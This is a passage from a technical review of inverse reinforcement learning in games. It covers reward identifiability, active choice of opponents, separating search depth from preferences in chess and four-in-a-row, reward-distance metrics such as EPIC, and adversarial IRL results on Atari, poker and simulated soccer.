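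If the leader never changes its policy, a follower with n moves provides n − 1 equations for its d reward weights. Exact recovery again requires the equations to have rank d, so it is impossible if d exceeds n − 1. Bergerault and colleagues prove that strategic identifiability can fail too. They construct a game in which, whatever fixed policy the leader uses, no algorithm can guarantee a small loss with probability above one half, however many responses it observes.

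The proof needs only two moves for each side. Suppose the leader has always played a₁ and a₂ equally often. One possible follower gets 0.75 for b₁ and 0.25 for b₂ when the leader plays a₁, and the reverse when the leader plays a₂. For the other, the payoffs for b₁ and b₂ are swapped. Against the leader's even mix, both followers value b₁ and b₂ equally and choose each half the time, so their records are identical.

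Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower plays b₁. The leader should then always play a₁ against the first follower and a₂ against the second. With β = 1, the right choice earns 0.62 on average and the wrong one 0.38, but the analyst can only guess which is right. A similar pair of followers exists for any fixed policy, not just the even mix. The lemma shows that a record against one opponent cannot rule out this blind spot, not that every player exploits it.

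### Choosing opponents as experiments

The remedy is to vary the leader's policy, and Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm for deciding how. After a warm-up with a planned mixture of leader moves, it repeats three steps:

1. It finds the reward weights that make the responses so far most likely.
2. It selects the leader policy expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty about those weights the most.
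3. It observes one response to that policy and adds it to the record.

The second step uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the follower's choice probabilities would change if the weights changed slightly. For a leader policy μ, this is

I(μ) = β² × Cov[ψ_μ(b)],

where ψ_μ(b) holds the features of the follower's move b averaged over μ, and Cov is their covariance over the follower's predicted choices. If all the follower's moves have the same average features against some policy, the covariance is zero and the responses reveal nothing. The algorithm gives more credit for information about weights that are still uncertain.

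After K responses following the warm-up, the algorithm's loss is at most of order K^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. However, the length of the required warm-up grows exponentially with β times the largest allowed size of the weights. A reliable player almost never chooses an inferior move, so it takes a long record to learn how inferior each one is.

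Bergerault and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from recorded elephant movements. The park has 23 accessible locations on a five-by-five grid. Rangers choose a probability for each of 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher with β ≈ 2.165 chooses one of the locations. The poacher's reward has three features: how much of the location the patrol covers, how valuable its animals are, and the product of the two. The true weights were 0, 1 and −2/3, so the poacher cares about patrols only because they threaten the catch.

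The simulation used 50 random seeds and up to 1,600 poacher choices. The active method approximately matched or beat every alternative. Some alternatives used random patrols, drawn either once or afresh each round. Others learned from a ready-made equilibrium, which the active method did not have. On the rangers' original objective, the best equilibrium-based method was nearly as good as the active method. The active method had a clearer advantage when the analysts reused the inferred reward for ten other patrol objectives, chosen to be as varied as possible. Equilibrium play had revealed much of what mattered for the original objective, but less of what mattered for the others.

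Random variation in an opponent's play can be a weak substitute for planned variation. In a second simulated game, only one of the leader's moves revealed anything about the follower's reward. The active method found that move quickly, while the methods that chose leader policies at random fell further behind as the number of uninformative moves grew.

Self-play records are close to the fixed-policy case, because a program that learns by playing itself faces opponents that play the way it does. Even thousands of these games show its payoffs averaged over only a narrow range of replies. An auditor trying to infer the program's objective should therefore choose unusual opponents, especially ones against which the candidate rewards predict different moves.

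An auditor who suspects that a chess engine values material for its own sake could build an opponent that offers pieces only when accepting them lowers the engine's chance of winning. Even many games against weak opponents that lose pieces at random would provide little evidence, because capturing those pieces is usually also the best way to win.

### Where a real engine departs from the theory

The follower in these theorems knows the leader's policy and responds to it, but a conventional chess engine is not given its opponent's policy. It usually assumes that the opponent will choose the reply the engine itself rates best, so it will make the same choice in the same position against any opponent. New opponents are still useful because they lead the game into new positions, as the offered pieces do, but they don't provide the extra equations that they would in the theorems' setting.

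The analyst should compute each move's value against the opponent the engine assumes. Otherwise, the analyst could infer false preferences, such as a dislike of traps that a weak opponent would have fallen into. Retraining the engine against every new opponent would bring it closer to the follower in the theory, but the retrained engine might no longer have the goal the auditor set out to measure.

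A second assumption is that the reward's features are known. In the poaching simulation, the true reward was a weighted sum of the three features given to the algorithm. Nobody has a complete list of features for a trained engine's reward, and varying the opponents does not make up for a missing one.

The engine's β is also unknown, and often no value of β describes its play. With fixed settings and a fixed search budget, many engines play the same move every time they see a position. Their mistakes come from limited search or a faulty evaluation, so an engine may repeat one serious error every time and never make a minor one. The equations for noisy players use the logarithm of each move's frequency, which is undefined for a move the engine never plays. An auditor can make some engines sample moves from a Boltzmann distribution, but the auditor then chooses β, so it does not measure the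 engine's skill.

Long games present a further obstacle. Bergerault and colleagues limit their theorems and experiments to games with a single simultaneous choice, and describe the extension to games with many successive positions as an open problem. Liao and colleagues cover successive positions, but when they estimate policies by counting moves, their guarantee requires the players to visit every state with some minimum probability. They can relax this requirement by assuming that a small set of features also describes how the players choose, but then the analyst must choose those features correctly too. After the opening, most chess positions occur in only one recorded game, so the analyst has one move from each and no frequencies to compare.

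## Telling limited search apart from different preferences

Suppose a chess player can capture a pawn on the first ply, but the capture lets the opponent win a rook three plies later. The player could instead make a quiet move that leaves material unchanged. For simplicity, treat material as the player's reward, with a pawn worth 1 and a rook 5. The capture is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 and the quiet move 0. A program that searches only one ply counts the pawn but not the rook, so it takes the pawn.

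An analyst who assumes that the program searches to the end of the game has to explain the capture by the program's preferences. If the program assigns w₁ to a pawn and w₂ to a rook, the capture is optimal only if w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, so the analyst must conclude that the program values a pawn at least as highly as a rook.

An analyst who allows for noisy choice makes a similar mistake. With β = 1, a player who sees only the pawn takes it 73% of the time. If the analyst knows β and fixes the pawn's value at 1, this rate fits a value of +1 for the whole sequence, so the analyst infers that the player doesn't mind losing a rook.

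### Moving the refutation

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by keeping the same pawn and rook at stake while changing the depth of the refutation (the sequence of moves that punishes the capture). The table shows how often four imaginary players, all with β = 1, would take the pawn.

| Rook lost on ply | Sees everything, rook worth 5 | Sees everything, rook worth 0 | Always searches 4 plies, rook worth 5 | Searches 2, 4 or 6 plies, rook worth 5 |
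|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 73% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 73% | 2% | 23% |
| 6 | 2% | 73% | 73% | 59% |
| 8 | 2% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Each player who sees everything behaves the same way in every row, because the value of the capture never changes. A choice that changes with the depth of the refutation is evidence of limited search. If the experimenter had tested only positions where the rook is lost on the eighth ply, three of the four players would have looked identical.

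Discounting can produce a similar pattern. A player who sees the whole sequence but multiplies rewards by 0.7 for each ply of delay values taking the pawn at −0.7 when the rook falls on ply 4 and at +0.2 when it falls on ply 6. The experimenter can tell this player from one who searches four plies by making the hidden loss larger. If the capture loses a queen (worth 9) on ply 6, the discounting player values it at −0.5 and usually declines, while the player who can't see that far takes the pawn as often as before. The player also needs to know that the opponent is strong, because otherwise they might take the pawn in the hope that the opponent will miss the refutation.

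Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, varied how far ahead people had to plan in a single-player puzzle. Participants had 60 seconds to draw a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, and the solver had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the paths of 65 participants with those of eight versions of a planner that differed only in planning depth. In each group of puzzles, the planner with the minimum depth those puzzles required matched participants' paths best.

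The participants had the same goal throughout, so their changes in planning depth did not reflect changes in what they wanted. The result also suggests that a person's search budget is not fixed. A chess player may search further when a free pawn looks suspicious, so the positions in a test should look equally dangerous at first glance. The evidence for deep planning is indirect, because Eluchans and colleagues compared how many gems people collected before they first turned back. Someone who avoided the dead ends by another method, such as working backwards from an isolated gem, could score as well on this measure as a deep planner.

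### Why random errors are not enough

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses, not on how hard it is to notice. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with three mazes. In the first, only a blue star is available, and the agent goes to it. In the second, both a blue and an orange star are present, and the agent goes to the orange one. In the third, the best route to the orange star has the same value as before but is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. No pair of rewards makes all three choices optimal. A Boltzmann model can't explain the difference between the last two choices either, because the true values are the same in both mazes.

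Some researchers let β vary with the situation, so that players choose more randomly in difficult positions. This would not explain why a player usually captures the pawn, because even at β = 0, a player choosing between two moves picks the worse one only half the time. The player who misses the rook takes the pawn 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, because with less noise the player more reliably chooses the move that looks better.

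### A hidden search budget

Jacob and colleagues propose a latent inference budget model, which treats the amount of search as a hidden quantity to infer along with the reward. It describes each move in three steps:

1. Player i draws a search budget b from a personal distribution, pᵢ(b).
2. The player runs a search algorithm for b steps, trying to maximise the reward R.
3. The player chooses a move using the values that the search has found by then, possibly with some noise.

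The analyst never observes b, and so adds up the probability of the move over all possible budgets:

Pᵢ(a | s) = Σ pᵢ(b) π(a | s; R, b),

where π(a | s; R, b) is the probability of move a after b steps of search. The last column of the table comes from this formula, for a player who searches two plies 30% of the time, four plies 50% and six plies 20%. When the rook falls on ply 4, only the two-ply searches miss it, so the player takes the pawn in 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 2% ≈ 23% of cases. The analyst looks for the reward and the budget distributions that make all the recorded moves most likely.

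Running a separate search for every possible budget would take a lot of computation. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and still return a usable answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so one run provides every term in the sum.

The model assumes that all players share the same reward and differ only in their search budgets. When this is true, the play of deep searchers reveals the reward that shallow searchers are also pursuing. But if two groups want different things, the analyst may wrongly attribute the difference in their play to how far they search.

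The first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, then evaluated the positions they reached using the distance to each exit and its reward. The fitted model predicted 44% of their next moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. The fitted model also recovered the agents' search depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β did not differ significantly between shallow and deep searchers.

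Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. If so, the method recovered the agents' limits better than their objectives. But some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose their moves partly at random. The test also favoured the method, because the data were generated by the same model that was then fitted to them. The Boltzmann model used for comparison was weak because it valued each step by the best exit reachable from there, with no penalty for distance, which can leave many steps tied.

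The second test used human chess games, with Monte Carlo tree search as the search algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly explores promising continuations and updates its estimate of how good each move is. Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to predict the next move and estimate the value of a position. They then kept the network fixed and used about 75,000 further moves to estimate the budgets of players grouped by Elo rating, by their opponents' ratings or by the time allowed.

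| Chess model, with players grouped by their own rating where relevant | Next moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 42.06% |
| Search with a fixed budget of 100 | 43.64% |
| Search with a fitted reliance on typical human moves | 43.77% |
| Search with a fitted budget | 44.17% |

The fitted budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and for slower games, as one would expect if they measured search. The gain in accuracy over the rival parameter was only 0.4 percentage points.

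In the chess test, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win rather than inferring anyone's objective, and they learned the value function before fitting the search budgets. If the players in the training data had liked attacking for its own sake, the network could have learned to predict attacking moves without anyone identifying that preference. The study shows that a search budget can usefully describe human play once the goal is given.

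### Inferring the goal behind a failed plan

Sequential inverse plan search makes assumptions about how an agent plans and uses them to infer its unknown goal. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues designed it for agents that plan a little, act and then plan again (*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, 2020). In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key to get closer to the gem, without realising that it first needed to collect two other keys, and gets stuck. An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out the blue gem as the goal, because a perfect planner seeking it would not have wasted the key.

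The agent in this model replans when it reaches the end of its current plan or an unexpected state. It draws a random budget of states to explore, then searches for a route. The search is partly random but favours states where the path cost so far plus the estimated distance to the goal is low. The distance estimate plays the same role as an evaluation function in chess. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the partial plan it has found.

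The algorithm keeps several hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each observed step, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that step. It discards unlikely hypotheses and sometimes proposes a new goal or revises a plan near the point where the plan stopped matching the observed steps. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that have that goal.

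Sequential inverse plan search extends plans only when new observations require it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that it inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian IRL baseline, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

The method needs a list of possible goals, a distribution of search budgets and a rule for estimating distance. If the observer overestimates how much the agent searches, a mistake can again look like evidence for a different goal. Applying the method to chess would also require a planner that allows for an opponent's replies, and a way to describe goals that a player may pursue to varying degrees, such as attacking or keeping material.

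### Fitting search and evaluation together

The most detailed attempt to separate search from evaluation uses a simpler game than chess. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of noughts and crosses played on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for a person to search completely.

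Their model estimates the value of a position, from the point of view of the player to move, as

V = w₀ × centre advantage + Σ wᵢ (C × own patternsᵢ − opponent's patternsᵢ) + noise.

The patterns are two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row. The factor C allows a pattern to count for more when its owner is about to move. For each move, the model follows these steps:

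1. It randomly overlooks some of the patterns on the board, to represent lapses of attention.
2. It explores the most promising line of play and evaluates the possible next moves.
3. It discards moves that look much worse than the best one and updates the values of earlier positions, assuming that each side picks its best option.
4. It stops with a fixed probability or returns to step 2.

The model then plays the move with the highest value, but occasionally it plays a random move instead. The researchers estimated the model's ten parameters separately for each person and summarised them with three measures. Planning depth is the average length of the model's best line, and heuristic quality is how closely its evaluations match the true results of positions under perfect play. The feature drop rate is how often the model overlooks a pattern.

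In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it. Removing the search or the lapses of attention made its predictions worse, and so did replacing each person's weights with the best possible ones. The size of the model's search also correlated with how long people took (0.35 on average), and in an experiment with ten participants, the squares it searched correlated with where they looked (0.54). These results would be hard to explain if people differed only in which patterns they liked.

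Another 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about 0.25 per session and their feature drop rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, while heuristic quality fell slightly. The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 Elo points gained to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. But among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth, attention and heuristic quality all improved over their first 100 games. Their evaluations were initially less accurate than those of the laboratory participants, so they had more room to improve.

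The researchers also limited people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth increased by 0.042 for each extra second, or about 0.6 over the full range, while heuristic quality did not change significantly. These results would be expected if more time allows more search but leaves the evaluation function the same. However, people also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, and their playing strength did not improve.

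The absolute planning depths are less certain than the changes in depth. The model's estimates of how far people planned ranged from four to six moves ahead, more than people reported. These estimates fell when the researchers added a rule that stopped the search once further thought was unlikely to change the decision. The researchers could not determine from the moves alone how strict this rule should be.

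The fitted weights are also weaker evidence about preferences than they may seem, because they measure what people think helps them win. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model predicted people's choices between two moves 3.6 percentage points better than a rival model that was given the correct move, and they take this as a sign that their model captures subjective preferences. But a person who overestimates how much two connected pieces help would make the same choices as someone who enjoys connecting them.

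### One step ahead in unfamiliar games

People may search much less when they have never played a game before. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play tic-tac-toe and a selection of 40 unfamiliar games, each only once. The games were similar to four in a row but differed in board size, move order or winning condition. Their Intuitive Gamer model looks one step ahead and gives higher values to moves that make progress towards its own goal or block the opponent's. It then chooses a move at random, with higher-valued moves more likely to be chosen.

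The Intuitive Gamer predicted people's moves better than an Expert Gamer model that searches about five steps ahead. Over 9,892 moves, it assigned the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, on a geometric average. It was the main component of the best-fitting mixture of models in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in some games where completing a line loses, and versions that searched deeper did about as well as it did towards the end of games, when there were fewer moves to consider.

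These results suggest that beginners use little search, but the main comparison does not isolate search depth. The Expert Gamer also has a more sophisticated evaluation function, so it could fit beginners' moves poorly because beginners evaluate positions differently. In a separate experiment, Collins and colleagues asked people to predict the results of new games before playing them, and tested changes to the model one at a time. Deeper search made the model's predictions less like people's. This is better evidence about depth, although it concerns how people imagine a game, not how they choose moves.

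### How far depth and weights trade off

A fit can return separate numbers for depth and weights even when the moves do not determine them separately. One ambiguity in the four-in-a-row model is exact, because doubling the noise has the same effect on play as halving every weight and the threshold for discarding moves. The researchers therefore set the variance of the noise to 1, just as one has to fix either β or the scale of a reward.

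The usual way to find other trade-offs is parameter recovery, which involves simulating players with known parameters, fitting the model to their moves and comparing the estimates with the known values. *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the four-in-a-row study, explains that this would have taken too much computation because each fit took about an hour on 20 processor cores. The researchers instead used two checks that needed less computation.

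The fitting procedure is partly random, so as one check of consistency, it was run twice on the same games. Across people, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.86 for planning depth, 0.77 for heuristic quality and 0.74 for the feature drop rate. Between different sessions with the same person, all three correlations were between 0.5 and 0.55. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. In the pawn example, an analyst who always assumed full lookahead would conclude every time that the player considered the rook worthless.

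For the other check, the researchers fixed one parameter at a constant and refitted the rest. If two parameters can explain the same moves, fixing one should make the other shift to compensate. Removing the search tree shifted almost every other parameter, including the feature weights. Someone who wrongly assumed that people did not look ahead would therefore have inferred different weights from the same games, mistaking effects of search for preferences.

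Van Opheusden and colleagues found that, when the model included search, no trade-off between the three summary measures could explain their results about experience or time pressure. This supports the claim that search depth increased. It is weaker evidence about particular preferences, because two people can have equally accurate evaluations while one overvalues the centre and the other overvalues pairs. The same difficulty affects attempts to fit chess evaluation weights through minimax search.

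A feature missing from the model could also look like a difference in search. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on most of a set of 10.9 million four-in-a-row games. On held-out test games, the best network assigned people's moves about 1.35 times the probability that the planning model did (geometric average), so people's play contained regularities that the planning model missed. They used the differences to suggest additions to the model, including an opening bias and a change in how it weighs defence. The defensive change closed only about a tenth of the gap. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out missing features, but they found the link between planning depth and playing strength in all 22 versions of the model where they could test it.

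Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, later applied the four-in-a-row model to ten patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain. They found that the patients planned less deeply and overlooked more patterns than people without this damage. They tested parameter recovery only for a simpler task with two successive choices, where the correlations between true and estimated parameters were all above 0.81. For the four-in-a-row model, they relied on the earlier checks of consistency.

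A full recovery study of all ten parameters might still take too much computation, but a smaller one looks feasible. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted 22 models to 330 sets of games and their main model to another 5,000, for a total of more than 12,000 fits. Adding a hundred simulated players would have increased that number by less than 1%. If half of these players differed only in search depth and the other half only in their weights, the results would show how often the method mistakes one kind of difference for the other.

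## Tests on agents whose reward is known

In a controlled test, researchers choose a reward, train an agent to maximise it, and record the agent's play. They give an IRL algorithm the record without the reward, then compare the reward it infers with the one they chose. An analyst who infers a reward from human chess games can't make this comparison, because there is no known correct answer.

### What counts as recovering a reward

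Researchers use three standards of success:

- Move prediction measures how much probability the fitted model gives to moves it has not seen.
- Fresh training uses the inferred reward to train a new agent from scratch, then scores that agent by the true reward.
- Reward comparison sets the two rewards side by side, ignoring differences that play cannot reveal, such as potential shaping and scale.

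A model can predict moves better without playing better. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained networks to play a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The networks copied an expert program's moves directly, without inferring a reward. As the training data grew from 80,000 to 5 million timesteps, the networks went from explaining 44% of the variance in the expert's moves to explaining 67%. But with every amount of data, they finished about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert, probably because small errors led to positions the expert had never reached, where the networks had no moves to copy.

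Testing an inferred reward by training a new agent on it can give misleading results. A correct reward fails if the training algorithm doesn't manage to maximise it, and a wrong reward can pass. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. If the inferred reward ranks A first but C above B, the new agent still goes to A, and the error appears only when A is out of reach. Similarly, a reward that ranked losing above drawing could pass a chess test against opponents the agent always beats.

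### A distance that ignores shaping and scale

To compare rewards directly, Gleave and colleagues devised the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the positions S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The second term then contributes −γΦ(s′), the third contributes Φ(s), and the remaining averages cancel, so the standard form is the same with or without shaping.

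The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores scale because correlation does. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The measured distance between two rewards depends on the transitions used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward that matched the true one except near a "mirage", where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on the moves of an expert, who almost never goes near the mirage, and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves. An analyst comparing rewards for chess would likewise need to include positions that strong players avoid.

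Another problem is that the random draws in the first step pair positions that no legal move connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) shows that a small EPIC distance does not limit the worst-case loss from pursuing the inferred reward instead of the true one, and proposes distances that account for the environment's transition probabilities.

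### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The early tests on video games used adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for large problems. It avoids solving the whole game again for each candidate reward by improving a reward and a policy together:

1. An untrained policy plays and records its moves.
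2. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the policy's.
3. The policy trains on a reward that is higher for moves the discriminator attributes to the expert.
4. The cycle repeats with the improved policy, ideally until the discriminator can only guess.

The discriminator's estimate that a move came from the expert has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)],

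where π is the current policy and f is the inferred reward. Once the policy plays exactly like the expert, D is one half everywhere, so f(s, a) = log π(a | s). This is the strange reward from the theory of identifiability, which reproduces the expert's play without explaining it.

Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can account for the shaping and g depends only on the position. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the position, each move has a single possible result, and the positions are sufficiently connected. In chess, a move has a single possible result only if the opponent's reply is predictable.

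In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the position-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a new agent trained on that reward played optimally after the transition probabilities changed. The unrestricted version produced a shaped reward, and an agent trained on it did only slightly better than random after the change.

Gleave and colleagues later obtained worse results in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives true returns, where higher is better, and EPIC distances measured on random moves.

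| Source of the reward | Distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 |
| Comparisons between stretches of play | 0.07 | – | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, position only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, position and move | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 |

The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on those rewards failed. A distance of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2, so the last reward was, if anything, slightly opposed to the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the inferred rewards were reasonable along the routes the first policy took but not in the other places a new agent visits early in training.

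### First attempts on video games

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), Tucker, Gleave and Russell tried to extend adversarial IRL from simulated robots to games played from screen images. A complex simulated robot's state is a few hundred numbers, while the standard Atari input has 28,224. They trained expert agents on each game's true reward and gave the algorithm eight recorded games.

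The basic method did no better than random play on Atari games, so they made three changes to stabilise training. They trained the discriminator on moves from several recent versions of the policy, because the latest 1,024 steps were too few. They rescaled the inferred reward after each update so that its average and spread stayed constant. In some versions, they also compressed each screen into a short list of numbers before passing it to the reward network. They designed a compression network that sorts pixels into object types, because standard ones tended to lose small objects such as the ball.

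In Catcher, a simple non-Atari game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions scored about as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the larger set of moves, and compression made no difference. The only Atari game with reported scores is Enduro, a car racing game. The expert scored over 400 points and the basic method scored zero. The improved versions scored some points, but far fewer than the expert. Their cars accelerated and stayed on the road but did not avoid other vehicles.

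One reason for the shortfall was that the discriminator partly memorised the eight games. When Tucker and colleagues showed it new games by the same expert, it wrongly attributed more than half of the moves to the policy. More data reduced this problem but did not remove it. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the discriminator separates the two players perfectly and gives all the policy's moves the same score, so the policy has no indication of which moves to change. Another reason was that the compression network had learned from random play, which reaches few of the important situations in a game.

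Tucker and colleagues scored the policy trained alongside the reward rather than a new agent trained on the inferred reward. Given the maze results, even their success in Catcher does not show that the inferred reward could train a new agent.

### Later results on games

Later work has produced much better players. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer a probability distribution over action values and calculate the reward from it. They compared their method, QVIRL, with three others on two Atari games, using 20 recorded games by an expert. A log-likelihood closer to zero means that a method better predicted the expert's moves in new games.

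| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 19.1 | −14.8 | 597 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn (single estimate of action values) | 20.0 | −12.4 | 740 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL (earlier Bayesian method) | −5.2 | −8.8 | 658 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.1 | 701 | −5.2 |

IQ-Learn had the highest average scores, but its lead over QVIRL was within the margin of error. QVIRL predicted moves best. In Pong, AVRIL predicted moves better than IQ-Learn but lost on average. QVIRL learns action values first, so its scores are more direct evidence about those values than about the reward.

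Bajgar and colleagues compared inferred rewards with the true ones in 100 small grid environments, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL's intervals accurately reflected how little the data revealed. Policies based on its average reward scored 71 on a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 100.

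Training new agents on inferred rewards has also worked on Atari games. A reward network could learn to read the score from the screen, so the experiments in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) masked the pixels that show it. The new agents beat the baseline method's agents in all six games tested.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tried to make adversarial training more stable by finding a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They had a language model propose and combine formulas, and the one they selected outperformed adversarial IRL on simulated robots and MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They selected it by how closely the trained policy's play matched the expert's, so the result concerns imitation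 and doesn't show whether the formula helps recover the true reward.

In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards from human poker games, trained new agents on them, and matched these agents against one trained on the game's payoff. The agent trained on a reward from adversarial IRL lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. When the researchers also trained the policy to copy the humans' moves during IRL, the agent trained on the resulting reward won 96 thousandths per hand. This was not a full control, because nobody knows the humans' true rewards. The win shows that the inferred reward was useful for training, but a reward can be useful because it gives hints about good play, even if the humans cared only about the payoff.

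The Klask study shows the same difficulty with a known reward. The expert's training had included a bonus for keeping the peg near the ball, which faded as training went on. Sohm and colleagues trained a discriminator on the expert's play and found that its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, which they take as confirmation of the bonus. But staying near the ball also helps to score goals, so an expert rewarded only for goals might have produced the same pattern. The discriminator was also of little use for training. Its score varied only between 0.50 and 0.52 with distance, and the agent trained on it drifted passively to the centre.

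### One record of soccer, six rewards

The effect of prior assumptions is clearest in an older study of simulated soccer. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) used a four-by-five grid on which two players move simultaneously. The player with the ball can carry it into the opponent's goal or shoot, and a shot's chance of scoring depends on the square it is taken from. When the players collide, possession may change.

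Lin and colleagues computed equilibrium policies for both players and gave them to the algorithm in full, so there was no sampling error. The algorithm then found the most probable reward, under a given prior, that made these policies an equilibrium. They repeated this with six priors, combining three guesses about what earns points with two assumptions about the reward's structure. Under the weaker assumption, all the rewards were unrelated. Under the stronger one, a shot's value depended only on the shooter's position, and all other actions in a given state earned the same reward.

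To test each inferred reward, a new player used it to compute an equilibrium policy, then played 10,000 rounds against an opponent that used the true reward. In these rounds, the ball changed hands in 40% of collisions instead of the earlier 60%. The table shows the share of rounds the new player won, excluding rounds without a winner.

| Prior guess about what earns points | Rewards unrelated | Structure assumed |
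|---|---|---|
| Having the ball | 0.0% | 49.6% |
| Carrying the ball to the correct end, or shooting | 37.6% | 49.7% |
| Carrying the ball into the correct goal, or shooting | 37.6% | 49.2% |

A player that knew the true reward won 50% of its games, and one that moved at random won 23%. All six inferred rewards explain the original policies perfectly, but one produced a player that did much worse than the random one. That player may have valued keeping the ball so highly that it had no reason to score. Assuming the right structure almost eliminated the differences between the inferred rewards, although a real analyst would have to know that structure in advance.

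The rules also affected how much the algorithm could learn from the play. When players rarely lost the ball in collisions, carrying it was safer than shooting from a distance. They therefore avoided many shots, and the algorithm estimated those shots' chances of scoring less accurately.

### What a successful test establishes

The soccer players followed the kind of policy that the algorithm assumed, and the experts in Bajgar and colleagues' tests were Boltzmann-rational, as QVIRL assumes. These successes show that a method can work when its behavioural model matches the agent, but not that the model matches a chess engine of unknown design or a human player. The same limit applies to the tests that recovered search budgets in mazes and risk parameters from simulated players.

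Researchers can test a method on agents that break its assumptions to see how much the mismatch matters. For example, they could apply a Boltzmann model to a chess program that is built only to win but searches just two plies. If the method inferred a preference for material, its earlier success with Boltzmann-rational agents would be weak evidence that it is reliable on real engines.

Trained agents raise a further problem, because researchers know the reward they used in training but not necessarily the goal the agent acquired. If IRL finds a preference for material in a program trained only to win, the result may be wrong, or IRL may have detected a goal that the program acquired by accident. Lin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by computing the players' policies directly from the reward, which is feasible for a game with 800 states but not for chess.

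## Fitting preferences to trained agents whose objective is uncertain

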